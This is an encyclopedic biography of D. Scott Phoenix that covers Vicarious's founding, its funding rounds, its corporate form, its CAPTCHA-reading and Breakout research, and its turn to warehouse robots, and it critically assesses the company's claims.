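# D. Scott Phoenix: co-founder and CEO of Vicarious, Intrinsic executive and investor

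## Education, first companies and the decision to build human-level AI

D. Scott Phoenix (born 1982) is an American entrepreneur and investor. He earned a degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 2007, started a customer-survey company called Frogmetrics in 2008, and spent time at the venture firm Founders Fund. In 2010 he and the researcher Dileep George founded Vicarious, an artificial intelligence company. Phoenix ran it until 2022, when Alphabet's robotics software company Intrinsic bought the business. He then worked for about a year as Intrinsic's chief product officer and chief revenue officer. Since 2023 he has been a partner at Fifty Years, a venture firm that invests in very young science and engineering companies.

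Vicarious set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. In *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016), Phoenix defined it more precisely as a program that takes in the same sensory experience as a person between birth and adulthood and learns the same concepts and abilities from it. He wanted a specific definition because the term "AI" had become so loose that it could cover a spam filter, and because people tended to stop calling a problem AI once someone had solved it. Since his definition specifies the input as well as the result, a machine that reached human skill by reading more text than anyone could read in a lifetime would not strictly meet it.

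Phoenix thought nothing on sale at the time came close to human-level AI. Siri, IBM's Watson and Google's self-driving car each did one kind of job and could not easily learn another. In a 2015 World Economic Forum interview, *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter*, he compared such systems to ants. A certain beetle lives in ants' nests and eats the workers and larvae, but the ants tolerate it because it makes the sounds of a queen. The ants follow a rule that usually works and have no wider picture of the world to check it against.

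Few people were trying to build more general AI in 2010. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that revived interest in the field, was still two years away. Fifty Years, in announcing Phoenix's appointment, called AI "deeply unpopular" at the time and recalled, with some exaggeration, that "no one was funding AI companies". George had already spent several years at an AI start-up, and DeepMind, a London company with much the same ambition as Vicarious, also began in 2010. But a founder who told investors that he meant to build a human-level mind could expect some skepticism.

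### Education and early jobs

Phoenix started his first company at 16, according to a profile by the executive coach Sue Heilbronner, which would put it in 1998 or 1999. There is no record of what the company did. He earned a Bachelor of Applied Science in computer science and entrepreneurship from the University of Pennsylvania at 24 or 25, older than most graduates. Heilbronner mentions "a few companies" between the first one and Vicarious, so he may have spent some of the years before he graduated working on them.

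The sources give only a line each to two of his early jobs, at OnlySecure, which NetShops acquired, and at MarchingOrder. The World Economic Forum's *Scott Phoenix*, a speaker's biography, lists him as "CXO" of both companies, while Metis Strategy's *Scott Phoenix, Co-Founder of Vicarious* (2016) calls him "an executive" at both. The two biographies are hardly independent sources. Both also credit him with design work in exactly 16 magazines and 3 museums, among them the Institute for Contemporary Art in Philadelphia, and they probably derive from one text that he or Vicarious supplied. Zonebourse's *David Phoenix*, an investor database entry, gives the title as Chief Experience Officer, the person responsible for customers' experience of a product, but attaches it to NetShops. He may have kept the title after the acquisition, or the database may have confused the two companies.

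NetShops was an online retailer in Omaha, Nebraska. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Netshops.com Finds Its Niche*, it bought and built more than 150 small specialist shops, selling products such as hammocks, dartboards and toddler beds, and had sales of around $62 million. Because NetShops grew partly by buying websites, it is a plausible buyer for OnlySecure, though it is unclear exactly what OnlySecure sold. MarchingOrder makes software for graduation ceremonies that checks graduates in and displays their names on a screen. A press release from Herff Jones, a partner of the firm, names Tyler Mullins as MarchingOrder's co-founder and president. Phoenix's biographies do not claim that he founded it.

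He also designed games and digital art. TEDAI's conference biography, *Scott Phoenix*, lists an open source game among his work before Vicarious but does not give its title.

### Frogmetrics and Founders Fund

Frogmetrics is the earliest of his companies for which there is much evidence outside his own biographies. Phoenix founded it with Jeremy Mims and was its chief executive. In the summer of 2008 it went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme that gives new companies a little money and a few months of coaching in return for shares.

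Frogmetrics wanted to put touchscreens in restaurants, shops and other premises. Altss' *Frogmetrics*, a listing in an investor database, describes how the product worked. Customers at the till used the device to answer a few questions about their visit and could leave contact details. Frogmetrics pooled the answers from all of a client's locations, picked out the statistics that seemed most important and showed them to the owner in a web browser. This gave the client early warning of bad service at a particular branch and a list of people to advertise to. Munich Startup's *Frogmetrics* also mentions researchers as possible clients and describes a mobile device that delivered its data in real time.

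Munich Startup lists Frogmetrics as a closed New York company with two to ten employees, and Altss lists it as inactive. The public record doesn't include its closing date, revenue or clients, or any sign that it was sold. Frogmetrics left the programme as the financial crisis broke in autumn 2008. That was a bad time to sell new equipment to restaurants, which may or may not have caused the company to close. Mims went on to co-found OwnLocal. According to the Online News Association's *Jeremy Mims*, Y Combinator also backed that company, which came to run digital marketing for more than 3,500 local media companies.

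Phoenix then became an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a role in which a venture firm hosts a founder who is working out his or her next company. Intrinsic's biography, *D. Scott Phoenix*, and most of the others mention the post, but none gives its dates. He must have held it between Frogmetrics and 2010. Founders Fund later led the first institutional round of investment in Vicarious, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others to develop image recognition* (2012).

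### The "last invention"

If Phoenix's memory is right, the idea behind Vicarious was older than any of these jobs. In *Five insights*, an interview with the online magazine Freethink, he said it came to him in the shower when he was 20, which would have been 2002 or 2003. He was trying to rank everything he could conceivably do with his life by how much joy it would bring him, and it struck him that a human-level AI would be "the last invention anyone would need to create". In Heilbronner's account, he was 19 or 20 and reasoned that a human-level AI could help with any problem a human could solve. Building the first one would therefore in effect solve all the other problems, so none of them could rank above it.

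According to Fifty Years, Phoenix chose AGI as the "highest reward-to-effort idea that could make humanity better". This is a different criterion from joy, though he may well have used both. He also told Heilbronner that there was "a moral imperative" to build AGI because of all that went wrong each day without it. These recollections date from after the company was founded and may make his choice seem tidier than it was.

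The British mathematician I. J. Good used a similar phrase in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Phoenix's version leaves out this condition (he thought in 2015 that the dangers of AI got more worry than they deserved). It also requires only a machine that matches a person, rather than one that far surpasses the cleverest person, as Good's does.

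Phoenix cited speed and numbers to explain how human-level AI could finish inventing when the world's billions of people have not. Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* quotes him as expecting help with cancer, fusion power and cheap space travel "in hours or days". In *Five insights* he compared an AI with a human cancer researcher, who reads the literature, forms a mental model of the disease, runs experiments on cells and corrects the model. The AI, he said, could read every article ever written on cancer and the human body, then run its experiments in parallel, without sleep, through 800,000 robotic arms in a warehouse. Even if it were no smarter than a person, he said, it would think 30,000 years' worth of thoughts every second.

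Phoenix gave no derivation for the figure of thirty thousand years a second, which is about a trillion times human speed. In the World Economic Forum interview he estimated that computers improve about a thousandfold every ten years. At that rate, it would take four decades to get from a machine that thinks at human speed to one that thinks a trillion times faster. Faster thinking also doesn't make cells grow faster. A million arms can run a million experiments at once, but a three-week experiment still takes three weeks, and medical researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. The argument holds up best for problems that can be solved by thought alone, but "hours or days" for cancer looks like salesmanship.

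A weaker claim would have been enough for Phoenix's purpose, since an AI that only sped up most research would still rank above most other things a 20-year-old might do. But ranking options by reward alone puts one this large first even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Phoenix saw that the choice therefore depended on the chance of success, and he next asked whether he was 100 years too early, or 500.

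He decided that he was not, and offered five trends as grounds:

- the growth of computing power
- a better understanding of the brain, with fast, high-resolution imaging of neural tissue
- the availability of data sets
- the availability of experienced people
- the availability of capital

Phoenix gave numbers only for the first trend, the growth of computing power. He told the World Economic Forum that a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a frog's, and that evolution took some 250 million years to produce that increase, while computers improve a thousandfold in a decade. That rate means doubling every year. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years, which gives a factor of 32 in a decade. His comparison also sets a count of neurons against a measure of computing speed. These problems matter less than his next point, that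 a great deal of computing power already lay idle and the harder task was to understand and copy the neocortex, the part of the brain with which people learn and reason. If so, computing power was not holding the field back, and although he could say that brain science was improving, he gave no estimate of how far it still had to go.

The last item, the availability of capital, can hardly have been a reason to start an AI company in 2010 if, as his later employer says, nobody was funding them then. Phoenix was probably describing conditions after Vicarious had found investors.

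Phoenix's sense of timing has held up better than his reasons for it. AI took off within a few years of 2010, and computing power, data, skilled people and money all drove it, but brain imaging did not. AlexNet and its successors were artificial neural networks, a technique that Phoenix still dismissed in 2015 as a "very coarse" approximation of the brain dating from the 1970s and 1980s.

Airbnb's success gave Phoenix another reason not to be put off by the oddness of the idea. He told Freethink that when he first met Airbnb's founders, he expected the business to last about six months, until a guest or a host committed a murder. He concluded that every great company rests on a hypothesis that sounds wrong. That may be true, but many failed companies also rested on such hypotheses, so the lesson doesn't help predict which companies will succeed.

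### Dileep George and the founding of Vicarious

Phoenix could program and had started companies, but his biographies show no research post before 2010. The plan depended on the neocortex, so it needed someone who had studied it, as George had. Astera's *Dileep George*, a biography from the institute where he now heads AI research, lists a first degree from IIT Bombay and a master's and doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot hand-held computer, and Donna Dubinsky. There he and Hawkins developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory in which the neocortex learns patterns and sequences at several levels, each building on what the level below has found. He left Numenta in 2010 to join Phoenix.

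In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dileep George* episode, George contrasted his brain-inspired approach with the Blue Brain project, which tried to simulate a brain by wiring together very detailed models of single neurons. He thought the neuron models were good but the plan was hopeless, because when such a simulation fails to behave like a brain, nobody knows what to fix. It was like getting the model of one transistor right and then guessing at the wiring of a microprocessor without knowing any Boolean logic.

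He preferred to work in a loop, taking a finding from neuroscience, asking what purpose it could serve in processing information, building a model that does the same task, and using the model to suggest what biologists should look for next. In one experiment he cited, the subject sees a textured triangle on a textured background. Neurons in the visual cortex first settle on where the edges are, then fill in the surface from the edges towards the middle. He also pointed out that the visual cortex has far more connections running backwards, from higher levels to lower ones, than forwards. Details like these can help an engineer choose which designs to try, but they don't show how many more such details remain to be found.

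George was franker than Phoenix about timelines, telling Fridman that they are "very, very hard to predict" and that one can be wrong in either direction. He recalled a 1900 *New York Times* article that put human flight a century away, three years before the Wright brothers flew. The article actually appeared in October 1903, about two months before the flight, and guessed that it would take between one million and ten million years. Phoenix was also fond of the Wright brothers, as outsiders who beat better-funded rivals. The story is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is near, since someone who put flight a century away in 1810 would have been about right.

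In the World Economic Forum interview, Phoenix argued against pursuing the work at a university. He said academics have to publish within about nine months of receiving a grant while also teaching, which makes it hard to try anything far from the usual methods. A company could also put more researchers on a single project than an academic group could. By 2016 Vicarious had about 30 people.

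## Raising about $250 million for AI research

Vicarious released no product in its first seven years, so it depended on investors to pay its researchers. It announced rounds of $15 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and $50 million in 2017, and raised smaller or undisclosed sums in between. The company later said it had raised more than $250 million in total, roughly twice the sum of the published amounts.

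### The pitch

The founders explained their plan on television in February 2011, when the company launched. Bloomberg's transcript of the interview, *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems*, lists Phoenix as Scott Brown. This was probably an earlier name of his, since other accounts name only Phoenix and George as founders.

They would begin with a vision system that could recognise objects in photographs and videos. The system would then learn cause and effect by interacting with its surroundings, which George expected to transform robotics in about ten years. Human-like intelligence would build on that knowledge and might arrive within about 15 years, around 2026, if everything went well. The early steps could also be useful on their own, for example in checking tissue slides for cancer or sorting pictures on Facebook. By 2014 Phoenix had a shorter version for investors,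 telling them that people were doing a lot of things "that computers should be able to do", according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm*.

Phoenix also told Bloomberg that an AI company was cheap to start because its main cost was researchers. This was consistent with his view that ideas about the brain were scarcer than computing power.

He thought that product deadlines did as much harm as the publishing deadlines that had put him off universities, so he promised no early product and wanted investors to fund a place free of both. In *Vicarious*, a page by his investor OS Fund, he said that companies organised around products breed incentives and politics that are "toxic for long-term research".

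This was a lot to ask of an ordinary venture fund, which usually has about ten years to return money to its own investors. In 2012 George said commercial products were several years away. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine*, an interview from 2015 or later, suggested that the first full product might not appear until 2031. Phoenix knew that this limited which investors would back the company. In TechCrunch's report on the 2012 round, which the forum post *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M* reproduces, he said he was lucky to have found investors who wanted to use AI to "help humanity thrive", and that many others spoke a very different language.

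Investors could still hope for earlier returns. Phoenix told High in 2016 that the research would produce valuable technology along the way, which he called its "exhaust". He told ZDNet that Vicarious would license parts of its work or put them into products, but that these would be a side effect and would not decide what the researchers did next. For example, a vision program might be used in a phone or a factory robot while the team kept working towards general intelligence.

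Turning a research program into something a factory can rely on takes engineers, testing and a customer willing to put up with early faults. The comparison to exhaust, which an engine produces without extra work, makes this sound too easy. Phoenix conceded in 2017 that getting to applications took "a lot of applied research".

### The rounds from 2011 to 2017

The launch money came partly from Founders Fund, where Phoenix had worked out the idea. Other investors included the venture firm Felicis Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Facebook technology chief Adam D'Angelo and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. Phoenix would say only that the sum was less than $10 million.

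In August 2012 Vicarious (2012) announced a $15 million Series A, its first large round, to expand research and development. Good Ventures, an investment firm that Moskovitz had founded, led the round, and Moskovitz joined the board. The firm was for-profit but had promised all its earnings to a charitable foundation, so it had less reason than most investors to hurry Vicarious towards a sale. Founders Fund invested again, alongside Open Field Capital, Steve Brown and Zarco Investment Group.

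Vicarious raised $40 million in March 2014, five months after it said its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests meant to keep programs out of websites. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher invested in the round. Phoenix said the next technical goal was a computer that understood textures as well as shapes, and that Vicarious would not be profitable soon.

Accounts differ on who led this round. When it closed, VentureBeat named Formation 8, Lonsdale's venture firm. Business Insider's *From Jeff Bezos to Mark Zuckerberg, here are the billionaires investing in robots* called Zuckerberg and Musk lead investors. Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming* noted that several news reports named Musk as the lead, but Phoenix declined to comment on whether Musk was involved and confirmed only that Formation 8 had taken part. Formation 8 most likely led the round,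 because the lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms for everyone else, which is routine work for a venture firm. Journalists may have used "lead" to mean "most famous".

Musk said in a CNBC interview that June, quoted in Weiss's *Elon Musk* (2014), that he was not looking for a return from Vicarious or from DeepMind, which he had also backed. He wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI because he thought it might turn out to be dangerous. Peter Thiel of Founders Fund may also have had mixed motives. In 2012, readers of the forum post wondered how he reconciled his stake in Vicarious with his support for the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the same danger. One guessed that a shareholding might give him some influence over the company's direction.

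In April 2014 four more technology founders added to the round: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Jerry Yang of Yahoo and Janus Friis of Skype. Phoenix did not disclose the amount, telling TechCrunch only that it was not "angel-sized", meaning it was more than individuals usually invest in young companies.

Industrial companies invested next. In November 2014 Vicarious raised $12 million from a group that included the venture arm of ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots. VentureBeat found the same figure in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *ABB VC Unit Invests in Vicarious Artificial Intelligence* (Shepard, 2014) reports that ABB's share was under $10 million. Samsung and the Indian technology company Wipro followed in spring 2015. Phoenix said each investment was in the "millions" but below $20 million, according to *Samsung, Wipro Follow Jeff Bezos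 in Funding AI Startup Vicarious*. The research could improve these backers' products, but Phoenix did not offer them a quick result either. On Vicarious's website, he described his technology as "a very long-term bet" that he wanted to connect with other long-term bets at big companies.

Vicarious's last announced round was a $50 million Series C in July 2017. Khosla Ventures led the round, and the firm's chief technology officer, Sven Strohband, joined Vicarious's board. Phoenix told VentureBeat (2017) that the money would expand the research team. The company had 50 employees by then. He said earlier investors had contributed again but would not name them.

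All three large rounds were probably led by investors who already had a connection to the company. Moskovitz and Lonsdale had invested at the launch, and a press list on Vicarious's website names Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, as a 2014 investor. Loyal backers are a good sign because they know the company best, but they also have a stake to protect, so an outside lead investor would have given a more independent opinion of what Vicarious was worth.

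### The missing $128 million

The three large rounds total $105 million, but in July 2017 Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017) and SiliconANGLE (2017) both put the figure at $122 million. Wellfound's *Vicarious AI Funding Information* accounts for the other $17 million, with $5 million for the launch and $12 million for the ABB round.

| Date | Main investors | Published amount | Part of the $122 million |
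|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Founders Fund, Moskovitz, Lonsdale | under $10 million | $5 million |
| August 2012 | Good Ventures | $15 million | $15 million |
| March 2014 | Formation 8, Zuckerberg, Musk, Kutcher | $40 million | $40 million |
| April 2014 | Bezos, Benioff, Yang, Friis | none | none |
| November 2014 | ABB and others | $12 million | $12 million |
| Spring 2015 | Samsung, Wipro | under $20 million each | none |
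| July 2017 | Khosla Ventures | $50 million | $50 million |

It is uncertain how much Vicarious raised at launch. VentureBeat's total of $56 million just before the ABB round leaves only about $1 million for the launch, while its total of $60 million in March 2014 leaves $5 million. More importantly, the $122 million seems to exclude money from the four founders who invested in April 2014, and from Samsung and Wipro. Vicarious had therefore raised more than $122 million by 2017, but it is unclear how much more.

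The higher figure comes from Vicarious, which claimed on its website to have "over $250M" from investors, about $128 million more than the press total. Samsung and Wipro can account for less than $40 million of the difference, and probably much less. Business Standard (2015) put Wipro's entire venture fund at $100 million and reported that it had invested $5 million in another company that year. At least $88 million remains unexplained. If Bezos, Benioff, Yang and Friis had supplied all of it, they would have invested an average of at least $22 million each, and their addition to the 2014 round would have been more than twice the size of the round itself.

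Vicarious more likely raised money after July 2017 without announcing it. There are two hints of this. TEDAI's biography of Phoenix, which gives a total of about $250 million, lists the venture firm DCVC among the backers, although DCVC does not appear in the company's announcements of its large rounds. And LittleSis' *Vicarious AI*, a copy of a database entry from late 2020 or after, lists the latest round as "Series Unknown", although the last announced round was a Series C. But the same entry still gives a total of $122 million, and there is no public record of the date, amount or lead investor of any later round.

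The company was not consistent about the total either. After the 2022 sale, Vicarious claimed on its LinkedIn page to have raised "over $200M". That would leave a gap of $78 million, which the undisclosed investments of 2014 and 2015 could just about account for. The figure of $250 million may well be right, but Phoenix and his company are the only sources for it.

### The flexible purpose corporation

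Phoenix raised money from people who shared his aims, but shareholders can still sue the directors of an ordinary company for giving up profit for a social cause. In October 2011 California created two kinds of for-profit company to deal with this problem, the flexible purpose corporation and the benefit corporation. Vicarious became a flexible purpose corporation, which is why its legal name is Vicarious FPC.

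A flexible purpose corporation had shareholders and a board and paid tax like any other for-profit company, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained. The difference lay in its articles of incorporation, the founding document, which had to name a "special purpose". According to the California Legislature's *2011 California Code* (2011), this could be any charitable or public activity open to a nonprofit public benefit corporation. It could also be to improve the company's effects, or limit the harm it did, in any of three areas:

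- its employees, suppliers, customers and creditors
- the community and society
- the environment

The company could then spend money on that purpose without having to maximise profit, in the reading of the lawyers Adler & Colvin (2011).

Benefit corporations had to follow stricter rules and produce more paperwork than flexible purpose corporations, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Flexible Purpose Corporation vs. Benefit Corporation* (2012). Gibson Dunn predicted that people would confuse the new forms, and some did, including ZDNet, which wrongly reported that Vicarious was not registered as a for-profit company.

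The founders appeared on Bloomberg in February 2011 as the heads of Vicarious Systems. The company must have converted between 1 January 2012, when the new law first allowed existing companies to do so, and 21 August 2012, when the announcement of the Series A used the name Vicarious FPC Inc. Good Ventures may have encouraged the change, since its foundation's stated mission was to "help humanity thrive", but nothing on record connects it to the conversion. California renamed the form "social purpose corporation" under a 2014 law, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1301* (2014), but the company still used the name Vicarious FPC, Inc. in its *Form 5500* (2023), a federal filing about its staff pension plan for 2022.

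In the 2016 interview with High, Phoenix discussed his decision to put social good ahead of investors' returns and argued that more companies should do the same. Vicarious's legal form allowed its directors to favour its special purpose but did not ensure that they would. Shareholders still elected the directors and, according to a California Legislature analysis, the bill kept shareholders' protections regarding profits. People outside the company who hoped to benefit from the special purpose gained no obvious way to enforce it. The purpose does not appear in the 2012 or 2017 funding announcement, so it is hard to judge whether the company kept to it. The owners could also still sell the business to an ordinary company, as they did in 2022.

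### Patient investors and the search for customers

Phoenix got the research time he wanted. Few of his backers had a strong reason to demand early sales. Good Ventures was going to give its profits away, Musk said he did not want profits, and the founders of Amazon and Facebook were rich enough to wait. The industrial investors had more use for a working product, but their stakes were small.

The drawback was that Vicarious went for years without customers to tell it whether its technology was useful. It also published little, so other scientists had few chances to find mistakes. Axios reported in 2017 that sceptics objected to the shortage of papers and the long, secretive research without a product. A company can do without one of these checks for a while, but because Vicarious lacked both, outsiders found it hard to tell whether it was making slow progress or none.

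DeepMind got long-term funding by selling itself to Google in early 2014 for an estimated $400 million, more than Vicarious claimed to have raised in total. Google could then pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising revenue. Vicarious stayed independent but had to raise more money from investors every few years.

By the 2017 round, Phoenix's promise had changed. He told Axios that Vicarious had always planned to build commercial products, that it was about to start field tests with customers, and that the new $50 million would be enough to bring a product to market. These claims are hard to reconcile with a first full product in 2031, though he may have had a simpler product in mind. Saying the money would be enough also set a rough deadline. If each of the 50 employees cost $300,000 a year in pay, equipment and rent, it would last a little over three years, or less if the team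 grew as he intended.

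## From research results to warehouse robots and the sale to Alphabet

Vicarious publicized two main research results before it had customers. The first was a vision model that read CAPTCHAs, which the company announced in 2013 but did not describe in a scientific paper until 2017. The second, also from 2017, was a program that learned the rules of the video game Breakout and used them to plan its moves. Phoenix and George presented both as steps towards human-level AI, but by 2020 Vicarious was selling the work of robots on packing lines.

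### How the Recursive Cortical Network reads letters

The vision model was the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN). RCN contains a model of how letters produce an image, and it reads a new image by searching for the letters that would best account for it, whereas an ordinary neural network learns to turn an image into a label. If x is the image and z is a full description of the letters, their outlines and their positions, RCN searches for the z that makes P(z | x) as large as possible. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x) is proportional to P(x | z) × P(z) for a given image, so a good description has to both fit the image and be a plausible arrangement of letters.

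In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli traced the parts of RCN to features of the visual cortex. The cortex handles outlines and surfaces in separate groups of cells. RCN also represents them separately so that it can recognise a shape whatever its colour or texture, much as a person can recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

The outlines form a hierarchy, which George, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described in *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model*. Short line segments are at the bottom, corners and other combinations are in the middle, and whole objects such as letters are at the top. Different letters share many of the same lower parts. To cope with distortion, RCN groups slightly shifted copies of a part into a "pool" and can use any of them. Pooling alone would let the strokes of an A drift apart, so sideways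 connections between neighbouring pools rule out choices that would break the outline.

Once RCN has learned its letters from examples, it reads a CAPTCHA in three steps:

1. A fast forward pass works up from the edges in the image to a list of likely letters.
2. A backward pass starts from the likeliest letters and works down, finding the edges that each one would account for.
3. Where two candidates would account for the same edges, RCN keeps the combination that best explains the whole image. A "u" next to an "n" can contain a convincing "m", but choosing the "m" leaves some strokes unexplained.

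RCN therefore separates the letters and identifies them at the same time. If an A lies partly behind a B, RCN can treat the missing piece of the A as hidden. George gave this example in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017). Most earlier programs first cut the image into single letters and then identified each one, so CAPTCHA designers crowded the letters together to make the cutting hard.

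The connections in RCN form loops, so no efficient search method is certain to find even an approximately correct answer. The researchers relied on an order of calculation borrowed from the timing of activity in the cortex, which worked better in practice. Because RCN imitates the brain, it also shares some of the brain's weaknesses. George said in the Live Science article *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* that RCN would be hard to train on QR codes, which people can't read either.

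### The CAPTCHA dispute

In October 2013, Vicarious announced "success rates up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others (Vicarious, 2013). Researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken once a program can solve 1% of them, because a spammer's program can keep trying. Phoenix said in the press release that deep neural networks relied on "brute force", whereas RCN used "relatively minuscule amounts of data and computing power".

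The company's evidence was a video and a chart, which showed accuracy per character, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013). Journalists nonetheless reported that RCN could solve nine in ten CAPTCHAs. If errors fall at random, a program that gets 90% of characters right will solve only about 48% of seven-letter CAPTCHAs.

Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed. He had already heard as many as 50 such claims in a decade, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. He told Reuters that such stories had appeared every six months since 2003, as Vincent (2013) reported in *US startup claims to have 'solved' CAPTCHAs in a breakthrough for AI*, and that CAPTCHAs would use pictures if letters stopped working.

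Other scientists objected to the secrecy. Yann LeCun, then at New York University, pointed out that many researchers had published brain-inspired vision results on shared benchmarks. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had taught George, thought the result was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. George replied that writing papers ties researchers to a one-year horizon, and Phoenix added that he did not want to give spammers ideas. The concern about spammers was a reason to withhold the code, but Vicarious could have reported RCN's scores on a public benchmark without revealing how RCN worked.

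Four years later, George, Lehrach and colleagues (2017) published the method in *Science* as *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency*. RCN solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. People scored 87.4% on the reCAPTCHAs. Vicarious explained in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) that it could reach 90% only by tuning the model to a single style.

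RCN learned the reCAPTCHA letters from five examples of each character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, it did about as well as or slightly better than a deep learning system that had used about 300 times as much data. When the researchers spread the letters of a CAPTCHA farther apart, an ordinary neural network's accuracy fell sharply, but RCN's did not.

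The paper answers the complaint about secrecy, and Vicarious released a version of the code with it, though in 2013 the company had said it did not plan to. The paper also shows that RCN could break CAPTCHAs by the usual 1% standard, but not that this was as unusual as Vicarious had suggested. *The End is Nigh* (Aigrain and Mitchell, 2014) had already reported a general solver that broke every real-world type it was tried on without adjustment, including 33.34% of reCAPTCHAs and 5.33% of Yahoo's. RCN was far more accurate, but both programs passed the 1% mark. By 2017 Google had given up text CAPTCHAs, and many sites were using pictures, as von Ahn had predicted.

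RCN's advantage in learning from few examples also shrank quickly. George had told Live Science that other machine-learning systems needed millions of images to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed trained a neural network on the 500 reCAPTCHA training images that Vicarious had released, plus randomly warped copies of them. It failed on 12.3% of the 5,000 test images, against 33.4% for RCN and 12.6% for people, even though it also had to distinguish capital letters from small ones. Five hundred CAPTCHAs contain more letters than the few hundred characters from which RCN learned, so RCN may still have needed less data, but the gap was far smaller than George's figure of millions implied.

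### Schema Networks and the claim to have beaten DeepMind

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Neural networks could learn to play it very well by trial and error, but a small change to the layout could ruin their play. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this with a program that learned the causes of events in the game instead of a habit of moving the paddle.

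A schema is a small rule of cause and effect. For example, if the ball is next to a brick now, the brick will disappear at the next step. All the conditions of a rule must hold for it to apply (a logical AND), but several rules can predict the same event (a logical OR). The program looks for a set of rules W that minimises

(1/D) |y − f_W(X)| + C |W|

Here X records what was present in D past observations, y records what happened next, and f_W(X) is what the rules predict. The first term counts wrong predictions, and the second penalises long or numerous rules. Finding the exact best set is too hard, so the program adds one rule at a time, choosing rules that never predict an event that didn't happen and that explain events the existing rules miss. To play, it picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the rules to find actions that lead to it.

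The researchers compared Schema Networks with two DeepMind methods. A3C learns by trial and error, and Progressive Networks extend it by adding a new network for each new task while keeping the old ones. The researchers trained A3C on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout and Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, then tested both on altered games without further training. In a separate test, they trained both for 200,000 frames on a game with randomly placed bricks that reduced the score, then moved all those bricks to one side.

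| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Half the bricks cost points | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

In a different test, Progressive Networks that had practised on the standard game needed much more training to cope with the wall in the middle, whereas Schema Networks could use the rules they already had.

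Schema Networks received a list of objects instead of the screen image. The list went down to single pixels of the paddle and bricks, with labels for the type and part of each, and the researchers assumed that a separate vision system would supply it. To make the comparison fairer, they gave one version of A3C the image plus 34 extra layers of data marking shapes and parts of the paddle. That version still did much worse on most of the games, so the object data doesn't explain the whole difference. However, A3C, unlike Schema Networks, was not designed around lists of objects.

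The investment firm Fifty Years overstated the result when it later wrote that Vicarious "beat DeepMind at Atari". Vicarious tested only its own versions of one Atari game, and it trained the DeepMind methods itself. It gave one of them, A3C, 200,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's best-known Atari program had used 50 million per game. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so it is hard to say how well A3C had learned the original game before they changed it. They also acknowledged that their games were much simpler than the real world, with no chance events and no doubt about where anything was.

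When given a list of the objects on the screen, Schema Networks adapted to altered versions of Breakout far better than Vicarious's implementations of two DeepMind methods. The result was interesting because people adapt to such changes easily and the neural networks of the time did not.

Phoenix is listed last of 12 authors on the *Science* paper and ninth of ten on *Schema Networks*, just before George. Axios named George as the leader of the CAPTCHA research, although in some fields the last author is the head of the laboratory. Ken Kansky and Tom Silver were the contacts for *Schema Networks*. Phoenix also co-authored a 2016 paper on learning visual features. It is unclear which ideas or experiments in these papers were his, but his part in raising money and presenting the results to the public is much better documented.

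Deep neural networks have led AI since then, above all large language models trained on huge amounts of text. In 2020 George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli still expected models like RCN to win in the longer term because they needed less data and generalised better, but this has not happened so far. The leading companies made neural networks more flexible largely by giving them far more data and computing power, the brute-force approach that Phoenix had criticised.

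### Robots as a service

George told WGBH in 2017 that Vicarious was applying its research to robots, which have to handle objects in changing surroundings and can't wait for thousands of training examples. There was also a commercial reason, as early products were meant to pay for the core technology and help improve it. The roadmap on Vicarious's website began with industrial applications, moved on to AI for robots in general and ended with general-purpose robots and human-level AI. The company compared this plan with those of Amazon, which started as a bookshop, and SpaceX, which launched satellites as a step towards a colony on Mars.

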